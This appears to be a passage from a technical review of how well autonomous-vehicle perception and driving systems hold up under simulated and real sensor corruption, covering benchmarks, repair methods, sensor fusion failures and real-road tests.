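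Xie and colleagues attribute part of the performance loss to errors in depth estimation. Some bird's-eye-view detectors estimate how far away each pixel is before placing its features on the map, so a wrong depth puts a car in the wrong spot. Snow and darkness caused the largest depth errors and also the largest losses in detection. Detectors with a separate depth step retained 28% to 65% of their clean NDS, compared with 55% to 77% for those without one. This comparison is confounded, because most of the depth-based detectors also used much smaller images and had no comparable pre-training.

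### Do more accurate detectors hold up better?

Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both found that detectors with higher scores on clean data generally also have higher absolute scores under corruption. This is partly arithmetic, because if every detector lost a third of its score, the ranking would stay the same. The share of its clean score that a detector retains does not rise reliably with clean accuracy, and Xie and colleagues suspect that some newer models are overfitted to the standard dataset.

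Other design choices also affect robustness among equally accurate detectors. SOLOFusion, which combines information from a long series of past frames, had the lowest corruption error of the camera detectors in RoboBEV, at 93% of the DETR3D baseline. The two lidar detectors whose performance fell most on KITTI-C, PointPillars and 3DSSD, were both designed for efficiency, which Dong and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between efficiency and robustness.

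This trade-off may be avoidable. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) narrowed the layers of two lidar detectors, cut the number of points or grid cells they process, and trained them on clean and corrupted scans. Across two datasets and three object classes, average precision under corruption rose by 4.03 points over the original detectors, while processing time fell by 14% and peak memory by 38%.

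### Training on corrupted data

The obvious remedy is to train on corrupted data. Imitating particular sensor faults in the training data helps much more than generic augmentation, which alters the data without imitating particular faults. Dong and colleagues found that generic augmentation hardly helped in their tests.

Xie and colleagues retrained five camera detectors with the RoboBEV corruptions. The share of its clean score that BEVFormer retained under corruption rose from 60% to 74%, with almost no loss on clean images. Its NDS doubled in snow, from 0.19 to 0.38, and rose from 0.27 to 0.40 under motion blur. However, it gained only about 0.01 when some of the six cameras had failed, and DETR3D became slightly worse when frames were missing. A black image contains no information about the scene, so training on many of them does not teach a network what the camera missed. M-BEV, which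 trains the network to reconstruct masked camera views, helped more with this kind of fault, raising PETR's score after camera failures from 0.23 to 0.28.

The order of the training examples may matter as well. Han and colleagues made one corrupted copy of every clean scan, using six corruption types at level 4 of 5. Seven existing detectors then processed both versions, and the researchers calculated how much the combined detections changed:

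u = (mean change in confidence) + (mean loss of overlap between matched boxes) + 0.5 × (share of boxes without a match)

The detector trained on scenes in order of increasing u, from stable to fragile. The gain of 4.03 points is relative to the original detectors, and by itself it doesn't separate the effect of this ordering from the effect of corrupted training data.

A detector that trains on simulated snow and scores well on the same simulated snow may have learned the simulator's patterns without getting better at handling real snow. Xie and colleagues therefore say that developers who want to report a RoboBEV score should not train on the benchmark's corruptions, which repeats the rule from 2019.

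### Features from foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to narrower tasks. Its training images are far more varied than those in any driving dataset, so its internal features might be less affected by fog or noise.

Xie and colleagues replaced BEVDet's usual image network with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Without corrupted training data, this raised the share of performance retained under corruption from 58.5% to 59.1%, or to 61.2% with a more careful two-stage training procedure. Training on corrupted data without CLIP raised it to 82.1%, and combining the two raised it to 84.3%. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from training on corrupted data.

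The highest recent scores on the 27 corruptions need the same check. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboDistill, a detector that combines lidar with image features from the Segment Anything Model, a foundation model that outlines objects in pictures. On nuScenes-C, RoboDistill's mAP is 70.5 on clean data and averages 65.5 over the 27 corruptions, so it retains 93% of its clean score. BEVFusion, the best detector in the 2023 tests, averaged 61.0 and retained 89%. In simulated snow, rain, fog and sunlight, RoboDistill loses at most 2.5 points.

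However, Song and colleagues first adapted SAM to driving by corrupting images from datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes and training the network to reconstruct the clean originals. They used the benchmark's own corruption types for this, at all five levels. Their KITTI-C experiments make it possible to estimate how much that contributed. The figures are average precision for cars:

| Corruption | Original detector (Focals Conv) | With ordinary SAM | With SAM adapted on corrupted driving images |
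|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 34.8 | 58.0 | 85.5 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 56.8 | 86.8 |
| Fog | 44.6 | 69.3 | 85.8 |
| Strong sunlight | 81.0 | 83.2 | 85.9 |

The middle column is the better guide to performance in unfamiliar conditions. Ordinary SAM features help substantially in snow, rain and fog, but a large loss remains. The adapted version removes nearly all of that loss, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from training on driving images in general and how much from training on conditions like those in the test.

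Song and colleagues also pre-trained a network with one type of noise and evaluated it with others. They present the results as reconstruction losses, where lower is better, which would mean the network did worst on the noise it had trained on. The results make more sense if higher values are better, in which case the benefit of pre-training shrinks when the noise changes.

Corruptions that displace lidar points remain difficult even for RoboDistill. On nuScenes-C, its mAP falls to 48.3 with errors in correcting for the car's motion and to 47.3 with a reduced lidar field of view. On KITTI-C, fast-moving objects lower its score from 88.1 to 53.2. There is little room left for improvement in KITTI-C's four weather conditions, where the predecessor, *RoboFusion* (2024), was already within 0.4 points of RoboDistill.

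The large version of RoboDistill processes three frames per second on a data-centre graphics card, so a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres between frames. A smaller version processes 5.8 frames per second and loses about a point or less in most of the weather tests.

### Repairing the image, the point cloud or the map

Another approach leaves the detector's training alone, or nearly so, and tries to undo the damage first. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, the program mixes a clean image x with random noise ε:

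x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises, so the picture gradually disappears. The network gets x_t together with a weather-damaged version of the same scene and learns to predict ε. To repair a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, with the damaged image as a guide. Ten steps replace the original thousand to save time.

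After repairing the image, the program uses a detector to find objects in it and marks the same regions in the lidar scan. Another network then fills in missing points in those regions, adding more for sparser objects. He et al. report better results than earlier methods in KITTI-C's rain, fog and sunlight. The design has a weakness, because the lidar repair depends on the image. If the image detector misses a cyclist, the cyclist gets no extra points, and a false detection could make the program add points where there is no object.

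*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repairs a later stage, and first compared where in a camera-based system a repair works best. It measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas occupied by vehicles (intersection over union, or IoU). With noisy images, repairing the features of each camera image gave an IoU of 16.4%, repairing the final output gave 18.7%, and repairing the bird's-eye-view map between these two stages gave 31.6%.

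Their method predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own movement. It then adds whatever in the damaged current map fits the prediction:

f_repaired = f_predicted + α · g(f_predicted, f_damaged)

Here g is a network component that selects matching information, and α is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The idea is to rely on memory when the current image is poor.

Zhuo and colleagues tested on corruptions that were not used in training, which most of the other work does not do. They trained on fog, overexposure, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack, and tested on snow, camera failure, noise, darkness and a third attack. The gains carried over to the unseen corruptions. For a detector called LSS, IoU on the four unseen natural corruptions rose from between 8 and 10 to about 28, compared with 33 on clean images. The results on the training corruptions were practically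 the same.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, some of the unseen corruptions resemble the seen ones. Overexposure and darkness both multiply the image's brightness, and lost frames and camera failure both replace some of the six views. Snow is a harder test, and the method passed it. Second, the repaired scores are almost identical for every natural corruption, between 28.3 and 28.4 for LSS, which suggests that the output depends mostly on the prediction and little on the current image. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction cannot anticipate a car that suddenly drives into the scene. In a damaged image, such a car is the object that the vehicle most needs to detect. Recovery also varies between detectors. SimpleBEV, a more accurate detector, recovered to only about 34, compared with its original score of 56.

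### When the output is a path

For end-to-end models, researchers can measure the planned path instead of detections. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboDriveBench for models built on vision-language models, which are networks that process images and text and answer in text. From recorded nuScenes data, the model predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The benchmark has six sensor corruptions at three levels and five corruptions of the text prompt, with 5,689 frames for each type. The test is not closed-loop, because the recorded traffic does not react to the predicted path.

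The following table gives the error in the path and the share of predicted paths that collide with something, first on clean data and then averaged over the six sensor corruptions:

| Model | Language model? | Path error | Collision rate | Change in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.66 → 0.94 m | 0.13 → 0.65% | × 5.0 |
| VAD | No | 0.72 → 0.86 m | 0.22 → 0.52% | × 2.4 |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.69 → 0.81 m | 0.29 → 0.45% | × 1.6 |
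| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.95 → 1.09 m | 0.58 → 0.56% | × 0.96 |
| RoboDriveVLM | Yes | 0.39 → 0.44 m | 0.14 → 0.18% | × 1.3 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based models are more robust to sensor corruption. This is true when each model is compared with its own performance on clean data, and OpenEMMA even seems to improve under corruption. But OpenEMMA's ratio looks good because its clean-data performance is poor: its paths collide more often on clean data than VAD's do under corruption. DriveVLM has fewer collisions than VAD in only three of the six conditions. UniAD's average collision rate depends heavily on motion blur, where the rate is 1.18%. Its path error in that condition is also 1.18, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

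The language-based models may change so little because they can rely on the car's recent motion. OpenEMMA receives the car's speed and curvature over the past five seconds, and DriveVLM receives its path over the past two. A model that mostly extends this motion will perform almost as well when the image goes dark, but it will also not brake for a pedestrian. Liao and colleagues rebuilt both models on a common base, so the figures may not match those of the originals.

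RoboDriveVLM, the group's own model, has the best results overall and also uses lidar and radar. When words were missing from its prompt, as they might be after a transmission fault, its path error rose from 0.39 to 1.35 metres and its collision rate from 0.14% to 0.63%, far more than under any sensor corruption. With simulated conversation in the car, OpenEMMA produced no usable path in 2,919 of the 5,689 frames. Ordinary averages leave such frames out, so Liao and colleagues multiply the relative error by 1 plus the share of invalid answers, but the resulting factor of about 1.5 is a lenient penalty for giving no path in half the frames.

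One remedy is to let the model adapt to the test conditions. It predicts paths from the cameras alone, from lidar alone and from all inputs together, then trains itself to match the prediction it gives the highest probability. After 32 samples, the error with missing words fell to 0.67 metres. Collisions became rarer under all six sensor corruptions, but the path error fell only in darkness and rose slightly under the other five. The method assumes that the most confident prediction is the best one. It also needs samples of the new condition in advance, which a car driving into a fog bank does not have.

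The model in *PriorEye* (2026) retrieves stored views of the same place from outside the current drive, which dirt on the lens cannot affect. Under five simulated camera corruptions, including fingerprints and handprints, its driving score fell less than the comparison model's. When the researchers corrupted the stored views, the full model, which has two types of memory, lost 6.8% of its score, while a version with only one type lost 19.6%.

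## Do corruption tests predict what happens on a real road?

A corruption test predicts behaviour on the road only if the altered data degrade perception about as much as the real condition would, and a lower perception score goes with worse driving. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a test that is milder than reality creates false confidence because it doesn't expose failures that occur on the road, while one that is harsher, or wrong in some other way, creates false alarms that lead engineers to spend their time on flaws in the simulation.

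### Real snow and fog compared with simulated

The most favourable evidence for synthetic corruptions comes from segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many models, all trained on the same street images, on the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C at medium severity and on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation between the models' average scores on the two tests was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

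For single conditions, the correlation between models' scores was 0.87 for synthetic and real snow but only 0.35 for synthetic and real fog. It was 0.27 for the brightness corruption and real night, a poor pairing because that corruption makes images lighter. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than synthetic fog did, which suggests that part of the agreement comes from some models being better in general, not from similarity between simulated and real weather. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the losses are equally large. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would still be perfect. These results support using synthetic tests to choose between two models, but not to predict how well the chosen one will work in fog.

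Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, compared detection scores under real and simulated conditions. They drove about 700 km around Beijing in winter with a camera, a lidar and two 4D radars, then used four toolkits, including *MultiCorrupt* and the one by Dong and colleagues, to add similar conditions to clear recordings. The table gives average precision for cars from a lidar detector and a camera detector, both trained only on clean data. The ranges show how the scores varied across toolkits.

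| Condition | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Strong light | 31.1 | 24.6–33.2 | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 |

The real and simulated recordings show different traffic, which may explain why simulated snow appears too harsh for lidar and simulated fog too mild for cameras. Several unrelated lidar simulations produced exactly the same score, 33.2, which is probably the score on the unaltered recordings. If so, the detector did worse in those clear scenes than in real snow. Fog hardly affects radar, yet with data from one of the radars the detector scored 9.0 in the real fog recordings and 32.6 in light snow, so the foggy scenes were probably harder for other reasons, such as different traffic.

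Comparisons between the toolkits are more reliable because they altered the same scenes. In light snow, the lidar score ranged from 15.1 to 33.2 depending on the toolkit, so a claim that a detector is robust to simulated snow means little unless it names the simulator. Simulated misalignment between sensors cut the lidar score to between 3.7 and 6.8, while real misalignment, mostly from bumpy roads, left it at 40.2. This detector uses no camera, so misalignment between lidar and camera should not affect it. The score probably fell because the simulation moved the lidar points away from the labelled boxes.

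Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one, a generous margin. They also report an exact match between real and simulated fog for a detector trained on simulated data, but those figures are identical to the ones from a different experiment and may be a copying error.

### A stop sign and a test track

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology linked detection to stopping distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign in 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction, followed by 1,056 more severe ones. Five camera detectors examined each scene. The distance needed to stop, in metres, is

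d = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A scenario counted as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign. The researchers kept this dry-road distance in the rainy scenarios too, so the test was too lenient in rain.

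Dense fog, a low sun and night had the largest effects of the weather settings. Even on a clear day, when a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, confidence did not reach 0.75 until the car was 13.55 metres away. In rain at night, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then recovered as the car came closer.

The real-vehicle test consisted of two approaches to a stop sign that a person partly blocked. A human drove while the detectors processed the camera images. At 40 km/h, the average confidence was still zero at the 19-metre stopping distance and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 16 km/h, it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign before recovering. Late detection and unstable confidence therefore also occur outside the simulator when something partly hides the sign. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as qualitative validation of their simulations, but neither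 approach involved fog or rain, so the weather findings remain untested.

Test tracks offer more control. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests for 2026. Each layer changes a standard scenario, for example by adding darkness, glare, roadside clutter or bad weather, or by changing the other car's speed or heading. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers affect a production-grade camera and radar in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a collaboration between Euro NCAP and the testing company IDIADA. Robots drove the car through each manoeuvre, and satellite positioning gave the true distance to the target to within 2 centimetres, so the researchers could compare the same manoeuvre with and without a layer.

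Darkness clearly reduced how often the camera detected the other car and how accurately it measured distance and speed, but the radar's performance hardly changed. Changing the other car's heading, which Euro NCAP intended as a test of the control software, also made the camera miss more targets at 100 to 150 metres and increased the radar's sideways error. Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning software, without better sensors. They expect rain, fog, ice and dirt to have a significant effect, but didn't test them because Euro NCAP leaves those conditions to data from public roads.

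### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

None of these experiments let the degraded perception system drive. Lambertenghi and colleagues, the Munich group that corrupted live sensor data on a Volkswagen Passat, did so with two driving systems:

- The camera system is a small neural network modelled on DAVE-2, an early end-to-end design. It has eight main layers and outputs only a steering angle. It trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the test street.
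- The lidar system, Autoware Mini, is modular. It removes the ground from the point cloud, groups the remaining points into clusters and puts a box around each. A planner then finds a path around the boxes with the help of a detailed map.

The test street is a public road 450 metres long with three curves. It has no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings, and parked cars partly block the right-hand side. The car drove at a constant 20 km/h.

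The group applied 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations in three stages. Offline, they altered a 128-second recording and measured how much the output changed. For the camera system, this was the mean squared change in steering angle. For the lidar system, it was the share of original detections that survived and the shift in their positions. Next, they replayed recordings on the car's computers to see which perturbations ran fast enough. Finally, they altered the live data while the system drove, starting at the strongest level and weakening the perturbation after a failure. They recorded whether the car finished the route, how it failed, how far it strayed from its normal path and how unsteadily it steered.

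Offline results were a poor guide to individual perturbations:

| Perturbation | Offline effect | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: pixelation | Steering error 0.10 | Turned too sharply at the strongest level |
| Camera: filter that keeps only fine detail | Steering error 0.10 | Collision at the strongest level, after 96% of the route |
| Camera: image compression | Steering error 0.35 | Turned too sharply at three of five levels |
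| Camera: simulated raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Finished at the strongest level |
| Camera: contrast equalisation | Steering error 0.65 | Finished at the strongest level, with very unsteady steering |
| Lidar: noise on detected objects only | 97% of detections survived | Collision at all three levels |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% survived | Failed at all three levels |
| Lidar: random removal of points | 74% survived | Finished at the strongest level |
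| Lidar: removal of whole beams | 75% survived | Collision at two of three levels |

The last two rows show that perturbations with similar offline scores can affect driving differently. Random thinning and missing beams each removed about a quarter of the detections, but only missing beams led to collisions. This may be because random thinning leaves the outline of a parked car intact, while missing beams leave gaps that split it into separate clusters. Gaussian noise on the lidar points preserved 88% of detections but caused the only lidar run in which the car left the road on a straight section.

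Across all perturbations, larger offline errors tended to go with more failures. The rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56 for the camera system. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40, and the shift in position had no clear relationship with failures. However, none of the five camera settings with the largest offline errors was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. This comparison is weak evidence because there were only 119 road runs, about one per setting, so many settings share the same failure rate.

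The small number of runs also means that some failures could be due to chance. The results may not apply more widely, because the experiment used one car on one short street, at low speed and without crossing traffic. The steering model is far simpler than current end-to-end systems and was trained on the same street. The lidar system uses geometric clustering instead of a trained detector like those in the benchmarks. The offline measures compare each system's output with its own clean output, whereas benchmark scores compare it with labelled objects. The experiment therefore shows that a small average error offline doesn't prove that a car will drive safely, but it doesn't show how well mAP under corruption predicts the driving of a modern robotaxi.

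### Why small errors can lead to collisions

In a recording, the next image is the same whatever the network outputs. On the road, a steering error moves the car, so the next image shows the street from an unfamiliar position, where the network may make a larger error. Guan and colleagues describe this as a general difference between offline tests, which score a system in situations that a human driver reached, and closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions lead to the situations it is scored on.

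Mean squared error doesn't show whether an error persists. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase point 1° too far to the left, the car is about 1.2 metres off course after 20 metres unless something corrects it. If the same error alternates between left and right from frame to frame, the mean squared error is identical, but the car hardly leaves its path. For the lidar system, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked cars vanish from the detections and reappear a few frames later. In the runs that succeeded, the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres on average, but this average doesn't distinguish scattered misses from several in a row just as the planner chooses a path.

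The group never drove with five of the camera perturbations and 11 of the lidar ones because they took too long to compute. On the car, a lidar scan had to be ready within 200 milliseconds, during which the car travels 1.1 metres, and a camera image within 33 milliseconds. Offline tests have no such limit, and one of the lidar snow simulations needed about 35 seconds per scan. The excluded perturbations included the camera versions of fog and rain, which matter greatly in practice.

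A planner can tolerate a missed car on the far side of the street, but not one that blocks its path. Failures clustered at a few places on the route, several of them near the curves and parked cars. The same detection error may therefore be harmless on one stretch of road and cause a collision 50 metres later.

Choosing a better offline measure can make offline tests more predictive of driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for end-to-end systems with clean input. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no reliable relationship with closed-loop driving scores in a simulator. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those scores across eight systems. However,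 the system with the best offline collision score came fifth in the simulator, because it drove so cautiously that it was penalized for slowness. The sample is small and the driving was simulated, but the result suggests that robustness tests should measure errors by their consequences for driving.

### Training on perturbed data, then driving in real weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera system, adding one randomly perturbed copy of each training image to the dataset. They drove the full street three times in each of five real conditions. The deviation is the average distance from the normal path, measured only up to the failure in failed runs.

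| Condition | Runs finished, original | Runs finished, retrained | Average deviation, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 → 1.02 m |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 → 1.21 m |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 → 1.34 m |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 → 1.12 m |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 → 1.47 m |

In the four difficult conditions, the original system finished one run out of 12 and the retrained system finished all 12. This is the best evidence so far that crude synthetic perturbations can improve driving in real weather. But the retrained system also drove better in normal conditions, so part of the gain may come from extra and more varied training in general. A control system trained for equally long on ordinary variations of the clean images would have shown whether it did.

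The original system finished its run with the strongest simulated raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The simulated test used a slightly shorter route, so the results are not perfectly comparable, but an engineer who relied on the simulation would have approved the system for rain. With glare, the original system failed in both simulation and reality.

Gains can be much smaller when real bad-weather data are available. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog. With standard settings for the second stage, these detectors performed worse than those trained on real fog alone. After they raised the learning rate tenfold, synthetic fog improved mAP by at most 0.0117, or about one point out of 100. People had preferred the look of this fog to that of an older method in 93%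 of comparisons, so realistic appearance doesn't guarantee useful training data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. The Munich group started with a small network trained on little bad-weather data, which had much more room for improvement.

### What synthetic tests can still do

A synthetic test is repeatable, so engineers can run it after every software update and attribute a change in score to the update. The 2,028 simulated approaches to a stop sign would have been impractical on a road, where engineers can't control the fog and a failed test can injure someone. A synthetic test also isolates one cause, whereas the real and simulated recordings in *S2R-Bench* differ in traffic as well as weather.

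These strengths make synthetic tests useful for finding weaknesses and comparing versions of a system. A large performance loss offline is a good reason to investigate, and the correlations from Munich suggest that it usually means a higher risk of failure. A small loss is weaker evidence that a perturbation is safe, so engineers who can run only a few road tests should use some of them on perturbations that looked harmless offline. Few researchers check both steps between a synthetic test and the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

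## Does combining different kinds of sensor secure performance?

Each of the two driving systems on the Munich group's Volkswagen used a single kind of sensor, so the car had no other source of information about the street when the researchers corrupted the data. Most robotaxi companies combine cameras, lidar and radar, hoping that one sensor will detect what another misses. This works only if the software combines the data well and the sensors don't all fail together.

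### How a second sensor can make things worse

Suppose a camera and a lidar each measure the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 0.2 metres. If the errors are independent, the average of the two measurements has an error of 0.14 metres, which is better than either sensor alone. If low sun then raises the camera's error to 1 metre, the average has an error of √(0.2² + 1²)/2 ≈ 0.51 metres, and using the lidar alone would be more accurate. The best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is each sensor's current error. They give the lidar 96% of the weight and bring the error just below 0.2 metres, but the software can only choose them if it detects that the camera has deteriorated.

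The effect of a bad sensor on a full perception system depends on the system's design. With late fusion, the camera's own detector still works if the lidar fails, but the matching program needs a rule for handling a cyclist that only the camera has detected. In a common form of early fusion, separate camera and lidar networks each produce a bird's-eye map of features (numbers describing what is at each spot), and a third network stacks the two maps and detects objects in the result. If the lidar map is suddenly empty, the stack resembles nothing in the training data, and detection may fail even though the camera map is fine. Adaptive fusion adds a component that adjusts each sensor's weight according to the current input.

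### Losing the cameras and losing the lidar

BEVFusion stacks camera and lidar maps in this way and scores 66.9 mAP on clean nuScenes data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports its scores with one kind of sensor removed at a time. Without camera images, BEVFusion scored 56.2, about the same as the lidar-only detector CenterPoint. Without lidar, it scored 0.0, even though all six cameras were working and a camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same scenes. Six other fused detectors, including a second version of BEVFusion, also fell to 0.1 or less without lidar.

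The imbalance arises in training because lidar supplies exact distances. A network can score well by relying on them, so its camera branch never learns to locate objects on its own. Xie and colleagues also found that fused models performed much worse when lidar data were entirely absent.

A sensor that delivers bad data can do more harm than one that delivers none. In the second-heaviest of five levels of simulated snow, CenterPoint scored 11.9 with lidar alone, while seven detectors that combine lidar with camera images scored between 6.4 and 7.6 because the snowy images made their results worse. In darkness, however, fusion still improved performance. In the darkest setting, BEVFusion scored 62.1, compared with 56.3 for the lidar-only CenterPoint, even though the camera-only detector DETR3D scored 2.0.

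Faults in both sensors at once are a harder test. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied 16 corruptions, six of which pair a camera failure with a lidar fault, to six detectors that fuse cameras and lidar. On average, the detectors kept between 55% (BEVFusion) and 67% (CMT) of their clean NDS. Is-Fusion, which had the best clean score, kept 62%. Missing camera views, lost camera frames and incomplete lidar echoes each did little damage alone, but a camera failure combined with incomplete echoes did a lot, because each sensor had been compensating for the other's missing data. The benchmark never removes the lidar completely. Its most severe beam loss leaves 12 of 32 beams, so its results don't show the collapse to zero.

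They also tested four networks that map lane dividers, road edges and crossings. In simulated snow, the networks' mAP fell to 19–24, compared with 62–74 on clean data.

### Training a network to manage without a sensor

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which randomly withholds one kind of sensor during training so that the network can't rely on always having both. Zhang and colleagues used both sensors in half of the training samples, cameras alone in a quarter and lidar alone in a quarter. Dropout by itself raised BEVFusion's score without lidar from 0.0 to 12.1, but lowered its score with both sensors working by more than 10 points.

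Their own design, Grace-BEV, adds learned routing. It turns the camera images into a bird's-eye map in two ways, one guided by lidar distances and one from the images alone. A small network, the router, examines the average and maximum values of the lidar features and outputs a number α between 0 and 1:

camera map = α · (lidar-guided map) + (1 − α) · (image-only map)

Another component then multiplies each element of the camera and lidar maps by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which can suppress damaged features before detection. Performance depended heavily on the order of training. Zhang and colleagues trained the image-only path first, then the router and the fusion component with the rest fixed, and finally everything together. When they trained all parts together from the start, the score without lidar was only 4.8.

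| Detector | All sensors working | All cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion with modality dropout | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 62.1 | 41.0 |

CMT and MEFormer, two earlier detectors with about twice as many parameters as Grace-BEV, perform better when the lidar fails. CMT also trains with dropout, in the same proportions, and still scores high on clean data, so how much dropout lowers the clean score seems to depend on the architecture. Grace-BEV's advantage is that it makes an existing type of detector more robust with 1.2 million extra parameters and almost no extra computing time.

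Most of the recovery after a total loss of lidar comes from a well-trained camera path. When Zhang and colleagues bypassed the router and made the trained network use the image-only map, it still scored 31.6. Routing helps more with partial faults. Averaged over five kinds of failure, the router scored 48.9, compared with 39.1 for the image-only map and about 45 for simple rules based on the number or spread of lidar points. However, the router doesn't diagnose the lidar. With no lidar data at all, α fell only from 0.81 to 0.49 on average.

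Without lidar, Grace-BEV performs like a camera-only detector, at half its normal score. This is a good result for the loss of a sensor, but a vehicle driving at a speed suited to the full system would still have to slow down or stop.

### Driving with one degraded sensor

These scores come from recordings, but *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions, running red lights and other infractions.

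| System | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Fusion with equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

When the two sensors were weighted equally, a corrupted camera plus a perfect lidar scored lower than the corrupted camera alone. The gap may be chance, because it is smaller than the spread of about 6 points across three runs. Even so, adding a working sensor should have raised the score considerably, and it didn't. TransFuser, whose learned fusion weights depend on the scene's content, did much better.

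VG-SAF, the group's own system, estimates how unreliable each patch of the camera image and the lidar scan is. During training, a program adds faults to the data and records their location and strength, and the network learns to predict a higher variance V in the affected patches. The weight of a patch is proportional to exp(−ηV), where η is a learned constant. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the system therefore reduces the weight of that corner and still uses the rest of the image. A second weight sets how much the system relies on each sensor overall, and it contributed most of the improvement under heavy corruption.

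Dividing trust between the sensors has a drawback when both deteriorate, because the weights are relative. In that case, the lidar's weight fell sharply and the camera's rose, although the camera image was also getting worse. The faults in the main test also came from the 13 types used in training, though on new routes and with new random settings. One of these types, a colour shift, hardly changed the estimated reliability.

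### When two sensors miss the same object

Adaptive fusion can help only while at least one sensor still delivers useful data. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian with probability p = 0.001. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian with probability p², or one in a million. For two sensors with the same miss rate, the general formula is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

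where ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together).

| Correlation ρ | Both sensors miss | Chance that the camera misses a pedestrian whom the lidar has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 60% |

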